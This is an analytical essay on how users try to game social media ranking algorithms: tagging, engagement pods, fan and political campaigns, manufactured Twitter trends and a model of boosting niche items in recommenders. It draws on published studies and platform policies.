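*From threat to opportunity* (2025) takes a position between these, defining gaming as a strategic attempt to get a better outcome from an algorithmic system than its designers intended. By this definition, the opening line probably wouldn't count as gaming, since designers presumably want posts that people read. However, outsiders rarely know what the designers intended, and a company may want several things from its feed at once.

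The broad definition covers only actions based on a belief about the ranking. Someone who tags friends only to help them find a photo isn't gaming the ranking, even if the tags double the photo's reach. Typing #fyp out of habit isn't gaming either, but typing it in the belief that it helps is, even though the tag probably does little. The definition also excludes scams and fake accounts that have nothing to do with ranking. An act can meet the definition whether or not it is honest, harmful or successful.

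If adapting to the ranking counts as gaming it, then a person who taps "not interested" to see fewer football posts is gaming it, even though X provides the button for that purpose. People usually describe such behaviour more kindly. Data & Society's *Strategic Knowledge* (2021) praises teenagers who deliberately interact with certain TikTok videos to steer their feeds. One of them kept a second account to see what TikTok recommended to conservative users, and told his main account's followers what he found.

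People's purposes are also hard to observe. A researcher can count how many people tag absent friends, but can only find out whether they were trying to widen their audience by asking them or inferring it from patterns.

### The platforms' case for penalties

The companies' rules penalise only some of what counts as gaming in the broad sense, mainly engagement bait, spam and artificial engagement. Meta says it demotes engagement bait because feedback shows people dislike it, but the guideline gives no figures. Meta's *Spam* policy bans content meant to deceive, mislead or overwhelm people in order to raise viewership artificially. Users may not post or like at very high frequencies, buy, sell or trade engagement, or require others to like a post before they can see promised content. For example, a Page may not offer an iPhone for a like.

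One argument for such rules is that reach is limited. In an invented example, two bakers' posts get 1,000 views each. One baker starts begging for comments, and she gets 1,300 views while her rival gets 700. When the rival starts begging too, both return to 1,000, but readers have seen 2,000 requests for comments. A rule that stopped both bakers would leave their reach at 1,000 and give readers a better feed. Meta makes a simpler version of this argument when it complains that people who game the algorithm make it harder for "authentic creators" to find an audience.

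Artificial engagement also makes the data less useful for ranking. Real likes help the software find other people who would enjoy a post, while bought likes may lead it to show the post to people who won't. Much of this activity happens on a large scale. Meta says it removed more than 100 million fake Pages in 2024 that were using scripts to follow accounts.

X's policy distinguishes trading engagement from real agreement. Forty people may organise to repost a petition because they support it, but they may not agree to repost one another's holiday photos, even though the action is the same. The rule comes close to the false-signal definition and depends largely on the word "authentic". X also bans mass false reports and "follow churn", in which someone follows and then unfollows large numbers of accounts to raise their own follower count.

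X may penalize an account by locking it until its owner solves a puzzle, removing its posts from the For You and Following feeds, showing a post only on the poster's profile, or suspending the account. It permanently suspends accounts for severe violations, even on the first offense. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, how much Facebook reduces a post's reach can depend on the poster's past violations and on the software's confidence in its prediction.

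### The visibility game

People who depend on reach see the rules differently. In *Playing the visibility game*, Cotter (2019) studied aspiring and established Instagram influencers, who build a following and often earn money from it. From September 2017 to January 2018, Cotter read their discussions in closed Facebook groups and followed the blogs, videos and tools they mentioned. Group members had between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand followers.

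These influencers regarded learning about the ranking as part of their job. They read marketing blogs and ran what they called A/B tests, comparing two tactics on their own accounts. Many were sceptical of what they heard, and one asked whether anybody in the group worked for Instagram or whether everyone was repeating a myth. They broadly agreed that likes, comments and followers brought visibility, but drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

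One camp, which Cotter calls relational, believed Instagram's software could recognise real relationships. They answered every comment, commented on other people's posts and tried to make original pictures. The other camp, which practised simulation, believed the software couldn't tell a friend's comment from a stranger's. Some joined engagement pods, whose members agree to like and comment on each other's posts, and some pods set a minimum number of words so that comments would look real. Others followed people to get followed back, then unfollowed those who didn't.

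The false-signal definition counts only the simulators as gaming, while the broad one also counts the relational influencers, who answered comments partly because they expected the ranking to reward it. Cotter would rather replace the usual phrase, "gaming the system", with "playing the visibility game", because the usual phrase suggests a lone manipulator who has found a blueprint and can't lose. It also makes the system look independent of its owner, although Instagram, the game master in Cotter's analogy, writes the rules, changes them and decides who has broken them.

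This analogy explains the two camps well. People who had read the same advice chose different tactics because they had different ideas about what an influencer should be, so the ranking didn't dictate their behaviour. They still felt they had little choice about taking part. One wrote, "It sucks, but we can't change it, so you gotta just adapt". Some also thought the new ranking favoured accounts with money and time to spare, but Cotter's method can't test whether it did.

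Cotter's conclusion that influencers play by the rules, though not always by their spirit, is too generous to some of them. Instagram already banned bots, which some influencers admitted had once worked, and one member had learned how far to push pods only after "many bans under multiple accounts". Another defended pods because they weren't against Instagram's terms "yet". The study also can't show how common such tactics were, because people who join a group to discuss tactics are more likely than most to use them.

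### Who may draw the line

In *'Gaming the System'*, Petre, Duffy and Hund (2019) criticise how Google, Facebook and Instagram police gaming. They read the guidelines and press coverage of three cases in which the companies accused groups of users of gaming, then limited their visibility, suspended them or banned them. According to Rutgers University's *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices*, they found the boundaries of gaming vague and inconsistent, and thought they largely reflected the companies' material interests. They call this "platform paternalism", because the companies appear neutral while making decisions that suit their business.

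Petre gave an example in an interview for AdExchanger's *Research*. In May 2017 Facebook told publishers to stop using clickbait headlines and to put a call to action in their posts instead. In December it announced penalties for engagement bait, which included calls to action. Petre also objected that companies use moral language, calling approved tactics "organic" and people who use forbidden ones "schemers", and that journalists repeat these terms.

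The 2017 reversal is good evidence that Facebook was inconsistent but weaker evidence of its motive, because Facebook may have seen what publishers did with its advice and regretted giving it. On motive, Petre argues that the rules push people who want reach towards paying the platform for it. The iPhone rule fits this, since a Page can't buy likes from users but can buy an advertisement from Meta. But the rule also has an innocent explanation, because readers can recognise an advertisement but can't tell a bought like from any other. When a rule serves both the company and its readers, the rule alone doesn't show which of them it was meant for, and three cases that ended in punishment can't show how often their interests conflict.

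X is a more recent example of a company discouraging behaviour it once rewarded. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the ranking once favoured replies. Users who learned to ask for replies had therefore understood the old ranking correctly. X now labels posts that fish for replies.

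Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025) offers an answer to Petre's complaint about moral language. It accepts that the intentions of people who game the algorithm are "not always malicious" and objects to the result, a feed full of spam. On this view, a penalty need not imply bad intent. But Meta still uses the moral language Petre criticised, calling the behaviour "hacky" and the people it harms "authentic".

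Companies often defend deciding in private by arguing that openness invites gaming, as both *From threat to opportunity* and Cotter note. But secrecy also causes problems for the platforms. Bashir (2026) reports in *Crypto Users Are Seeing Less Crypto Content on X* that in January 2026 several cryptocurrency users accused Bier of deliberately suppressing their posts, while others blamed bots and a wider fall in interest. Ordinary users had no way to find out who was right.

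Publishing a rule doesn't give users any say in it. Users learned from Meta's public change log that the company had dropped fourteen guidelines at once in July 2025. One, *Inauthentic Sharing*, had lowered the reach of people who artificially boosted their views. Another, *Pages Predicted to be Spam*, had listed asking fans to share a post as one sign of a spam Page. Facebook still demotes individual posts that ask for shares.

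Petre accepts that somebody must draw a line and that it will always be somewhat arbitrary. She proposes giving more influence over it to a wider range of people who make content, especially those whose livelihoods depend on being seen. They know the effects of a sudden change better than anyone else. But they also compete for reach, so a panel of established influencers might ban whatever newcomers were using to catch up. Viewers would gain no extra say, although their dislike of bait is Meta's main reason for penalising it.

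## Tagging people to reach a larger audience

Someone may tag a friend in a holiday photo so that the friend sees it, so that the friend's friends see it, or because they expect the software to rank the photo higher. *Tag Me Maybe* (Savage, Monroy-Hernández et al., 2015) found all of these reasons in interviews with 120 Facebook users. The study suggested that gaming the ranking might bring audiences more unwanted posts but also more varied ones.

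One term for tagging is "public targeted sharing". An e-mail reaches the people the writer picks, and an ordinary public post reaches whoever happens to see it. A tagged post does both, because the tagged friends get a notification and everybody else can still come across it.

### A hundred and twenty short interviews

The researchers recruited 32 participants on Facebook, through invitations in groups and on randomly chosen pages, and 88 by approaching people in public places such as bus stops and parks. They went outdoors to avoid hearing only from very active users, and they left the word "tagging" out of the invitations so that people who rarely tag would still take part. Participants were 18 to 68 years old. Interviews lasted 8 to 40 minutes, with a median of 11.

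Each participant first wrote down examples of tagged posts, two on average. The interviewer then asked about tagging someone, being tagged, and seeing a post that tags somebody else. Participants discussed only the roles they had experienced. All of them had seen tagged posts, 87 per cent had been tagged, and 83 per cent had tagged someone. Two researchers looked for recurring ideas in the transcripts, discussed them with a third, and grouped them into five perceptions.

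| Perception | Participants | What they meant |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger relationships | 79% | A tag shows that somebody took the time to think of you |
| Surprising content | 61% | Tags bring people posts and strangers they would not normally meet on Facebook |
| Public image | 60% | Tags affect how others see you and the friends you tag |
| Unwanted content | 38% | Tags bring posts and notifications that people would rather not get |
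| Recollection | 33% | Tagged posts are a diary of who took part in your life |

Participants could hold several of these views, and held about 2.7 on average. None of the percentages measures how many people game the ranking. A person can believe that tags bring friends surprising posts without knowing that software ranks the feed. Remarks about the ranking came up under every heading except unwanted content, and the study gives no total for them. Savage and colleagues also urge caution in generalising, because the people they met outdoors came from particular cultural settings.

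The most common view, that tagging strengthens friendships, also matters for ranking. One man said he always commented when people tagged him, because they had taken the time to think of him. Some taggers relied on this goodwill. One said tagging let him work with loyal people who would promote his cause. Another, aged 21, tagged some friends hoping that others he hadn't seen in a while would notice the post, comment and get back in touch.

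Tagging also affects the tagged friend, because the post can appear on their profile. A 29-year-old man said that friends had tagged him in all their wedding photos, including those he wasn't in. He had posted nothing else, so visitors to his profile thought he was really into weddings. He considered removing the tags but felt it would be sad to distance himself from his friends' wedding. Although some of the tags were false, the couple were probably not gaming the ranking, because nothing he said suggests that they wanted more reach.

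### Three theories about tags

Some participants did have theories about how a tag affects the ranking, and the study quotes three of them. A 25-year-old woman believed that a comment from a tagged friend made the post "active" and pushed it to the top of the News Feed, so she sometimes tagged people in the post or its comments to get them to comment. A 41-year-old man thought that Facebook always ranks posts higher if they are tied to "verified, well known accounts", so he concluded that people have to choose carefully whom to tag. A 21-year-old man who tagged people to promote events thought the tag itself was enough to raise a post's ranking, because tagging was something "which Facebook loves and favors".

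The first theory implies that people should tag talkative friends, the second that they should tag famous ones, and the third that any friend will do. But all three predict that a tagged post will get more views, so a person who tags a friend and sees the views go up can take this as confirmation of whichever theory they already believed.

Views can also rise when all three theories are wrong, because a tag notifies the tagged friend and can put the post in front of that friend's audience even if the software doesn't favour the post. The tag can also prompt likes and comments, which the ranking uses.

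### Borrowing a friend's audience

The notification can reach the tagged friend even if the post would have been far down their feed. But according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, users can turn off notifications about tags. The software also scores some kinds of notification before deciding whether to send them, though Meta doesn't specify whether these include tags.

Tagging a friend can also reach that friend's audience, which is potentially much larger. Song (2014), then a product manager at Facebook, explained in *Showing Stories About Topics You Like* that if a friend tagged him in a photo, his own friends might see it in their News Feed, even if they weren't friends with the person who tagged him. Savage and colleagues wrote a year later that Facebook did not officially present tagging as a way to reach other social circles, although Song had already described it as one,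 at least for photos.

The number of people a tag can add depends on how much the two friend lists overlap. If a woman with 300 friends tags a cousin who also has 300, and they have 250 friends in common, the tag adds 50 possible viewers. Tagging a colleague who has 300 friends but shares only 20 with her adds 280. Five cousins like the first would together add at most 250, fewer than the one colleague. People who tag for reach can therefore gain more viewers by tagging friends from different parts of their lives, whose friends are also less likely to share the tagger's interests.

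These are only possible viewers. Meta's *Protect personal information* still warns that people tagged in a post may see it "along with their friends", but this describes who is allowed to see the post, whether or not the feed shows it to them. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists posts shared by friends, followed Pages and joined groups as the candidates for a person's feed. It doesn't mention posts by strangers that tag a friend. If Facebook does consider such a post, the post must be among the roughly 500 candidates kept after a first selection, and then rank high enough among them to appear near the top. The tagged friend can also keep it off their profile by turning on timeline review. Facebook asks for this review automatically if the tagger is not a friend.

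### Poetry for people who follow dance

The woman with the theory about comments also used tags to reach unfamiliar audiences. She looked for people who were interested in a subject and "whose audience will also care", but she wanted "a crossover". She would share something totally different, such as poetry, with audiences that followed people in dance.

Savage and colleagues explain that participants believed friends have similar tastes and that Facebook therefore keeps showing each circle more of the same. A tag can bring a post to a circle where posts like it are unusual. This reasoning is plausible, and tagging would reach the friend's audience even if the comment theory is wrong. But the woman's two aims conflict. Her poem is a welcome surprise to dance followers who care about poetry, but the others get something they never wanted. The study includes only her account, so we don't know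 what the followers thought of it.

A 20-year-old man had met several people through posts he was tagged in, which he called "spam", including some he wanted to collaborate with and others who shared his interests. His account is good evidence that unwanted posts can lead to welcome discoveries. It is also evidence that they seldom do, since he said it wasn't common to meet people through spam and called these cases "rare exceptions".

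Tagging worked less well for other participants. Some got so many notifications that they removed the tags, and some viewers thought the posts should have been private messages. Participants were most annoyed when companies tagged people, especially in advertisements, but they were more tolerant when a friend was selling something. One woman enjoyed seeing a friend's ceramics. Tags can also expose people to opposing opinions they don't want to see. A 24-year-old man tagged a friend who supported Barack Obama in anti-Obama posts "to mess with them", and was pleased to have been annoying.

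### How well the theories fit

The interviews recorded people's beliefs but did not measure what happened to any post, so the theories have to be checked against what Facebook has disclosed about its ranking. Those disclosures are incomplete, but they help to distinguish between the theories.

The comment theory best fits Facebook's old EdgeRank formula, in which a friend's comment added a new edge to the post. Suppose a viewer barely knows the person who wrote a day-old post, and it scores 0.1 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in her feed (all numbers here are invented). If the tagged friend, who is close to her, then comments, that adds 0.8 × 4 × 1 = 3.2. The post's score is now more than twenty times higher, and the post might well jump to the top.

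Facebook had replaced that formula by the time the study appeared, but the theory is still partly right. Meta says that Facebook considers older posts "with new activity" as well as new ones when it gathers candidates for a feed. The number of comments on a post is one of the ranking signals, and the software also predicts whether a viewer will comment. A friend's comment can therefore bring an old post back into consideration, though it can't guarantee the top position. X's model also predicts whether a viewer will reply, and that prediction adds to a post's score.

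Tagging friends can help a post reach more people even if the ranking software gives tags no special weight. Like the man who always commented when friends tagged him, people reply out of courtesy, and the software records the reply as a sign of interest in the post. Tagging a friend who ignores the notification doesn't have this effect.

The theory about well-known accounts is partly right, but it gives the wrong reason. Song announced in 2014 that when one Page tagged another, Facebook might show the post to some of the tagged Page's followers. His example was a post by Bleacher Report, a sports site, that tagged the basketball player Dwight Howard. If many people who liked both Pages also liked the post, Facebook treated this as a sign that it might interest people who followed Howard but not Bleacher Report.

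So the software checked for a connection between the two audiences, and tagging a famous name wasn't enough. A Facebook spokesperson told Digiday, a trade publication for marketers, that if a Page tagged another with an unrelated following, the tagged Page's followers would not see the post. Facebook didn't tell the Page when this happened. The 41-year-old's advice to choose carefully whom to tag was sound, although his explanation wasn't. The announcement covered only Pages, so it may not have applied to his own posts.

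A test like this also makes it harder for posts to cross over to new audiences. A dance company's followers would see a poetry Page's post only if people who already followed both Pages responded well to it. Song reported that people liked the posts Facebook showed them this way and rated them highly in surveys, but he published no figures. His account is consistent with the views of the participants who disliked companies' tagged posts, because Facebook had picked the posts in its trial for relevance.

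There is little sign that Facebook favours tags as such, though EdgeRank did in a narrow sense, because a tag was itself an edge. The 2026 description of the feed includes one signal about tags, which is how often a user interacts with posts where they are the main person tagged or mentioned. Facebook uses it to predict whether the user will open the list of people who reacted to a post, which is a minor prediction and unrelated to rewarding the author. Meta's descriptions of recommended posts on Facebook and its *Instagram Feed AI system* include no signals about tags. But these documents list about five signals for each prediction, and Facebook uses thousands, so a small bonus for tags could exist without appearing in them.

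Instagram has been more encouraging. In *Mythbusting the algorithm*, a video on Instagram's site for creators, the social media strategist Laurise McMillian tells worried users that tagging other accounts won't hurt a post and "might even help you". She gives no figures and doesn't explain how. Tagging could help because the ranking rewards it, or because tagged accounts sometimes share the post with their own followers.

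### Mentions on Twitter

The best measurements of what happens to posts that mention other accounts come from Twitter, and they are old. *Mining Features Associated with Effective Tweets* (Xu and Chawla, 2017) uses about 2.5 million tweets collected between November 2013 and April 2015 from 258 accounts: 138 large companies, 65 media outlets, 31 well-known investors and 24 chief executives. The paper defines a tweet's effectiveness as its total retweets, favourites and replies divided by the author's number of followers.

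Tweets that mentioned a few influential accounts did better than tweets that mentioned none, while tweets with more than eight mentions did badly. Xu and Chawla suggest that tweets with that many mentions are spam or look like it. Another possible explanation is the 140-character limit that tweets had at the time. If account names average ten characters, nine mentions with their @ signs and spaces take up 108, which leaves 32 for the message. The eight-mention threshold is therefore a poor guide to photo tags, which take up no room in the text.

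The correlation doesn't show that adding a mention to a given tweet would have helped it. Companies may mention influential accounts mostly when they have something interesting to announce, such as a partnership or an event. Most of the accounts studied had professional staff and large followings, so the results may not apply to someone with 200 friends.

In one example from the data, Campbell's Chunky, a soup brand with 10,000 followers, mentioned the Seattle Seahawks football team in a tweet about taking selfies in a supermarket. The tweet had two retweets before the team's account, which had 900,000 followers, retweeted it. Hundreds of fans then retweeted or favourited it.

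The tweet may not have become any more appealing. Two responses from 10,000 followers is one in 5,000. If the fans added 500 responses, which is a guess, that would be one in 1,800 of the team's followers. The response rate would have risen about threefold, while the audience grew to 90 times its original size. Most of the gain came from reaching the team's followers, and ranking probably contributed little, because Twitter did not introduce its ranked timeline until 2016.

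A reply also contains another user's name, but Twitter showed replies in the home timeline only to people who followed both the author and the person being replied to. On average, replies got about one eleventh of the engagement of other tweets. Naming someone in a reply therefore reached a much smaller audience than naming them in an ordinary tweet.

### Limits on tagging now

Platforms limit how many people a user can tag or mention, though the published figures don't all agree. Instagram allows at most five mentions in a comment. For a post, *Instagram Limits in 2026*, a guide by the social media software company Metricool, gives a limit of 20 accounts tagged or mentioned. Ayrshare, whose software publishes posts for customers, gives a limit of three mentions in the text of an Instagram post. The figures may differ because Ayrshare's covers only the text of posts submitted through Instagram's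 interface for outside software. Developers who use that interface get an error message if they tag too many people, according to Meta's *Instagram Platform*.

Limiting the number of tags per post does little to stop an author who gets readers to do the tagging. Suppose a travel agency posts "Tag a friend who needs a holiday" and 50 readers each name two friends in a comment. The agency gets 50 comments, which may help the post rank higher, and up to 100 people, none of whom it needs to know, get a notification that leads them to the post.

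The agency's post falls under Facebook's engagement-bait rule, which dates from December 2017. In *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, Silverman and Huang (2017) reported that staff had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts into categories to train a model that detects bait. Pages that repeatedly used bait would lose more reach than pages that used it once. The rule first applied to posts in English, and by June 2018 it covered 23 languages. Facebook extended it to comments in November 2018 and to the sound in videos in January 2019. The original announcement listed likes, shares and comments, and the current guideline also lists tags.

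Facebook has since become more lenient towards readers who respond to these requests. It used to demote comments that contained no words, which Social Media Today, a trade news site, took to include comments consisting only of a username. Meta dropped that guideline in July 2025, but the travel agency's post can still lose reach for requesting tags.

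## Boosting posts in organised groups

Engagement pods require members to comment on each other's posts, whereas a tagged friend may not comment. Fan clubs and political campaigns coordinate far more people than anyone could tag. All these groups face a free-rider problem. Members benefit when the group's posts spread even if they did nothing to help, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

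### Pods that enforce the exchange

Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar (2026), in *Influencer Cartels*, studied nine Instagram pods that one organiser ran in Telegram chat rooms. In most of these pods, if the baker wants comments on a photo of a new loaf, she must first like the last five posts that other members submitted and write a meaningful comment on each, so she doesn't choose whose posts she comments on. The next five members to submit a post must then do the same for her photo. A program checks that members follow the rule and penalises those who don't.

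Three of the pods accepted only posts about fitness and health, fashion and beauty, or travel and food. The other six, the general pods, took posts on any subject but required a minimum number of followers, from 1,000 to 100,000 depending on the pod. The minimum helps to keep large accounts in the pod. An influencer with 50,000 followers who comments on a stranger's photo may put it in front of some of those followers, but gets little in return if the stranger has only 500.

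The comments can also affect people who have never heard of the pod. A like or comment helps a post's rank and also makes Instagram more likely to show the post to the followers of whoever left it. If a fitness coach has to comment on the baker's post about a loaf, some of the coach's followers may see the post.

The organiser promised that members would "attract lucrative brand partnerships". Advertisers pay many smaller influencers according to their past engagement, and only 19 per cent of firms that used influencers tracked the resulting sales in the period studied. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the buying and selling of fake followers, views and other signs of influence, but its rule doesn't directly cover people who trade comments. Nobody knows how common pods are, since members try to make their comments look natural, but the researchers traced 21,068 Instagram accounts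 in this organiser's pods.

### General pods and single-topic pods

An advertiser wants comments from people who might care about the product. The pods' rules force members to write comments that look sincere, so Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar ignored the wording and judged each comment by who wrote it. They used a language model to convert the hashtags in each person's posts into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the commenter's list matched the post author's. A score of 1 is the closest possible match.

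For each of 8,507 authors, the researchers compared the pod members who had to comment, a commenter from outside the pods, and randomly chosen Instagram users.

| Type of pod | Outside commenter | Pod member | Random user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.574 | 0.516 | 0.503 |
| Single-topic | 0.585 | 0.562 | 0.509 |

Members of general pods were hardly more similar to the author than random users were. If an outside commenter is worth the full price to an advertiser and a random user is worth nothing, the general pod member in this table is worth 18 per cent of the price and the single-topic member 70 per cent. The study's estimates range from 3 to 18 per cent for general pods and from 60 to 85 per cent for single-topic ones, depending on the measure and the group of posts. Members of general pods also posted about the author's main subject only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 42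 per cent for outside commenters. An even spread across the six subjects would give 17 per cent.

The gap between the two kinds of pod is more reliable than the percentages. The main analysis used up to 100 posts per person from around the same date. The same calculation using everyone's posts from 2017 to 2020 gives about 58 per cent for general pods and nearly 100 per cent for single-topic ones. It also assumes that reaching a random user is worth nothing to a company, which is more realistic for a maker of climbing ropes than for a maker of toothpaste.

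Pods may not deliver the growth they promise, even though members' average likes per post rose from about 500 to 960 after joining, and their comments from 21 to 43. Accounts often grow anyway, and people who join a pod may be trying other tactics at the same time. Members in the sample had submitted only about 12 of their roughly 740 posts to these nine pods, so the compulsory comments can directly explain only a small part of the increase.

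### When a pod could benefit its members' followers

Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar also built a model in which some pods make people better off. It places topics around a circle, so two posts can be from 0 degrees apart (the same topic) to 180 degrees apart. When an influencer comments on a post, her followers see it. Their net benefit is the cosine of the angle minus the attention the post takes up, which is the sine of the angle up to 90 degrees and 1 beyond that. A post 30 degrees away gives them 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37, and a post 60 degrees away gives them 0.50 − 0.87 = −0.37. Followers therefore benefit from posts less than 45 degrees away.

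Without a pod, the influencer comments on too few posts, because she alone is harmed when a post bores her followers but shares the benefit with the post's author when it interests them. If she gets half the benefit, she comments only on posts whose topics are within about 27 degrees of her own. Her followers would also have enjoyed posts between 27 and 45 degrees away, and a pod restricted to related topics can get her to comment on them.

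A member of a general pod has to comment on other members' posts, however far their topics are from her own. These comments have no benefit on average, but they still take up her followers' attention. The model predicts that pods will take this form when advertising is lucrative and advertisers can't tell good engagement from bad. The useless comments also lower the price that advertisers will pay for any comment, so even the pods' own members would be better off with fewer pods.

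In this model, a post's value always falls as its topic gets further from the follower's interests, so the model can't account for followers enjoying an unexpected post outside those interests. Under that assumption, the woman who shared poetry with people who follow dance would be doing them a disservice. The data can't show whether she was, because the researchers measured how well commenters matched authors, not how followers felt about the posts they saw.

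### Fan clubs with a million helpers

A fan club can't check on a million people the way a pod's program checks five comments. In *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied how Chinese fans of pop singers manage without such checks. From 2021 to 2023, they observed 43 "core fans" from 12 fan clubs, each of whom helped to manage a club with more than 100,000 followers. They interviewed all 43, held three focus groups, and interviewed 15 "general fans", who take part in campaigns but don't plan them.

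Core fans develop a shared theory of how a platform's ranking works, test and refine it, and turn it into instructions. General fans then like, comment, repost and push hashtags as instructed. In earlier research that Xiao and colleagues cite, fans judged such theories by how the platform reacted, and the beliefs spread from the core groups to other fans.

With this division of labour, only a few people need a detailed theory of how ranking works, and the rest can follow a list of tasks. It also gives the core fans far more evidence than one person gets from a handful of posts. But if every fan joins in, the core fans have nothing to compare the results with. A mistaken theory can also spread widely, because general fans receive it as an instruction and have no say in strategy.

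The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to act because free riding gets worse as they grow. Fans seem to overcome this through attachment to the singer, a shared identity and the status of core fans. Less devoted groups have a harder time. According to research that Xiao and colleagues cite, more than 99 per cent of petitions for better privacy protection on Change.org never achieve their goal.

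The best evidence that some of the fans' theories were right is that companies changed their rankings in response. In 2023 Melon, South Korea's leading music streaming service, stopped counting muted plays. Fans had been playing songs repeatedly on mute to push them up its chart, and Melon would have had little reason to exclude these plays if they had not affected it. In December 2020 the Chinese platform Weibo moved entertainment topics to a separate trending list because fan campaigns were overshadowing public news on the main one. After a change like this, the fans' theory is out of date and they have to look for another.

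Observation and interviews can't show how high a song would have climbed without its fans. The core fans were also experienced organisers from famous clubs, so the study is a better guide to successful campaigns than to typical ones.

### Manufactured hashtags on Twitter

Researchers have used Twitter's trending list, which showed everyone in a country or region the same popular topics, to measure what an organised campaign gains from a ranking. The list's effect is usually hard to isolate, because people who tweet about the Super Bowl may have seen the hashtag on the list or may just be watching the game. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by studying hashtags that organisers had invented and that were not tied to any outside event.

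During India's 2019 general election, organisers for the BJP, one of the main parties, used WhatsApp groups to send volunteers documents containing a few hundred ready-made tweets. The volunteers posted these from their own accounts at an agreed time. Of 75 such campaigns, 62 made the national trending list the same day.

The other set contained 418 hashtags from Turkey, many of them advertising things such as gambling sites. Attackers took over tens of thousands of real people's accounts, tweeted a hashtag from them all at once with nonsense text, and deleted the tweets within seconds. The hashtag then trended with hardly any tweets left containing it. This method avoids the free-rider problem because the account owners don't have to agree to take part. Earlier researchers had estimated that up to half of Turkish trends came from such attacks.

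Schlessinger and colleagues removed the organisers' tweets and divided the rest according to whether the writer followed someone who had already used the hashtag. If not, they assumed the writer had found it on the trending list. A hashtag got 60 to 130 per cent more new tweets within five minutes of trending, but that was only about one extra tweet a minute. Half of the Indian hashtags had more than 5,268 tweets in total, so even an hour at that rate would have added only about 1 per cent to a typical hashtag's total.

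The extra tweets mattered more for where the hashtag spread. The list brought hashtags to parts of the network they would not otherwise have reached, and it helped new and less popular users find and spread material from outside their own circles. Tweet counts also leave out people who read a hashtag without tweeting. The division between the two groups is only approximate, because some people may have seen the hashtag in Twitter's ranked timeline.

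### Helping strangers to be seen

Some people boost strangers' posts because they believe the ranking treats those strangers unfairly. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to interact more with posts about books by marginalised authors. Unlike members of a pod, they expect no likes in return.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 Americans in May 2025 and found that 57 thought their actions affected what the software recommended to other people. Twenty had interacted with something so that others would see it, and 20 had avoided interacting with something so that others would see it less. In total, 32 had done at least one of these.

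Sixteen of the 20 boosters described promoting people or sources they liked or morally supported. One liked, shared, saved and commented on a video by a woman raising money. Eight of those who held back from engaging with posts wanted to limit content they considered harmful. One of them ignored a sensational news post on Facebook to avoid spreading misinformation.

The sample was small and came from people who take paid surveys online, so the share among all users could be quite different. The survey also asked about individual acts, not membership of organised campaigns.

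### How one insincere rating can rescue a niche taste

Fedorova and colleagues also used a mathematical model to work out when such boosting succeeds. In a small example of the mechanism, three readers rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0. A fourth reader, Sam, gives the opposite ratings.

A recommender with millions of users can't learn every rating, so the model assumes the recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings table. A pattern is a taste together with how strongly each reader shares it. Its weight is called its singular value, and the sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared ratings. Here the taste for the popular book has a singular value of √3, or about 1.73, and the taste for the niche book has a singular value of 1.

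If the software drops every pattern below 1.1, it has no information about Sam's taste. It estimates that Sam likes both books equally little and breaks the tie in favour of the more popular one. Collaborative filtering fails Sam here because too few people have similar records. The software ends up recommending the niche book to no one, although nobody intended to suppress it.

Now suppose Tom, one of the three mainstream readers, rates the niche book 0.9 although he doesn't care for it. The singular values rise to 1.87 and 1.15, so the model keeps both tastes. Sam gets the niche book, and Tom still gets the popular one because he rates it 1.

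In this example, the boost has to be between about 0.7 and 1. A rating of 0.5 would raise the lower value only to 1.06, and Sam would still get the wrong book. With a rating above 1, Tom would get the niche book himself.

Having more mainstream readers help by rating the niche book 0.9 can also make things worse, as the next table shows.

| Boosters | Singular values | What the readers get | Readers who get their favourite |
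|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 and 1.00 | The popular book for all | 3 of 4 |
| 1 | 1.87 and 1.15 | The favourite for each | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 2.15 and 1.00 | The popular book for all | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | 2.43 and 0.71 | The niche book for all | 1 of 4 |

When all three mainstream readers boost the niche book, it looks like a book mainstream readers enjoy. The software then finds one strong taste shared by everybody. The niche book fits that taste slightly better than the others because Sam likes it too, so the software recommends it to three people who don't want it.

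### The conditions for a gain without losers

Fedorova and colleagues model any number of users and items, and separate people's true tastes from the ratings they give. They prove that boosting is certain to work under some conditions. Their main result assumes that mainstream and minority users like entirely different things, that the boosted item has fans who like nothing else, and that nobody else likes it. The software's cut-off must also lie above the strongest minority taste and below the weakest mainstream one, so that without boosting the software loses all the minority tastes and keeps all the mainstream ones.

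Boosters must then rate the item lower than any mainstream user rates their own favourite, or some of them may end up with the item themselves. Their combined boost must also satisfy this condition:

cut-off² < min(s², b²n + f) − b × √p × a

Here s is the smallest mainstream singular value, b is the boost, n is the number of boosters, and f is the sum of the squared ratings from the item's own fans. The number of popular items is p, and a is the largest total rating that the boosters give to any one of them. The last term reduces the guarantee when boosters share the same favourites, which was the problem when all three of Sam's fellow readers joined in.

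Suppose nine popular books have 100 readers each, a niche book has ten, and each reader gives their one favourite a rating of 1. Five readers of each popular book, 45 in all, also rate the niche book 0.9. Then b²n + f is 36.45 + 10 = 46.45, which is less than s² = 100, and the last term is 0.9 × 3 × 5 = 13.5. The difference is 32.95, so boosting is guaranteed to work at any cut-off up to 5.74. Without boosting, the niche taste has a singular value of 3.16, so a twentieth of the mainstream readers can save it at cut-offs between 3.16 and 5.74. If all 45 boosters had the same favourite, the last term would be 121.5 and the guarantee would disappear, though boosting might still work.

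When the conditions hold, every mainstream user still gets their favourite and the boosted item's fans get theirs. Other minority users gain nothing, because the software still drops their tastes. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since Tom's boost worked without meeting them.

A real group would not know the cut-off or most of the other numbers. Fedorova and colleagues offer a procedure for choosing the size of the boost and prove that it works if the group's estimates are close enough. They also extend the result to mainstream and minority tastes that overlap, and to boosters who each choose their own rating. In that last case, they have no simple procedure for finding a successful boost.

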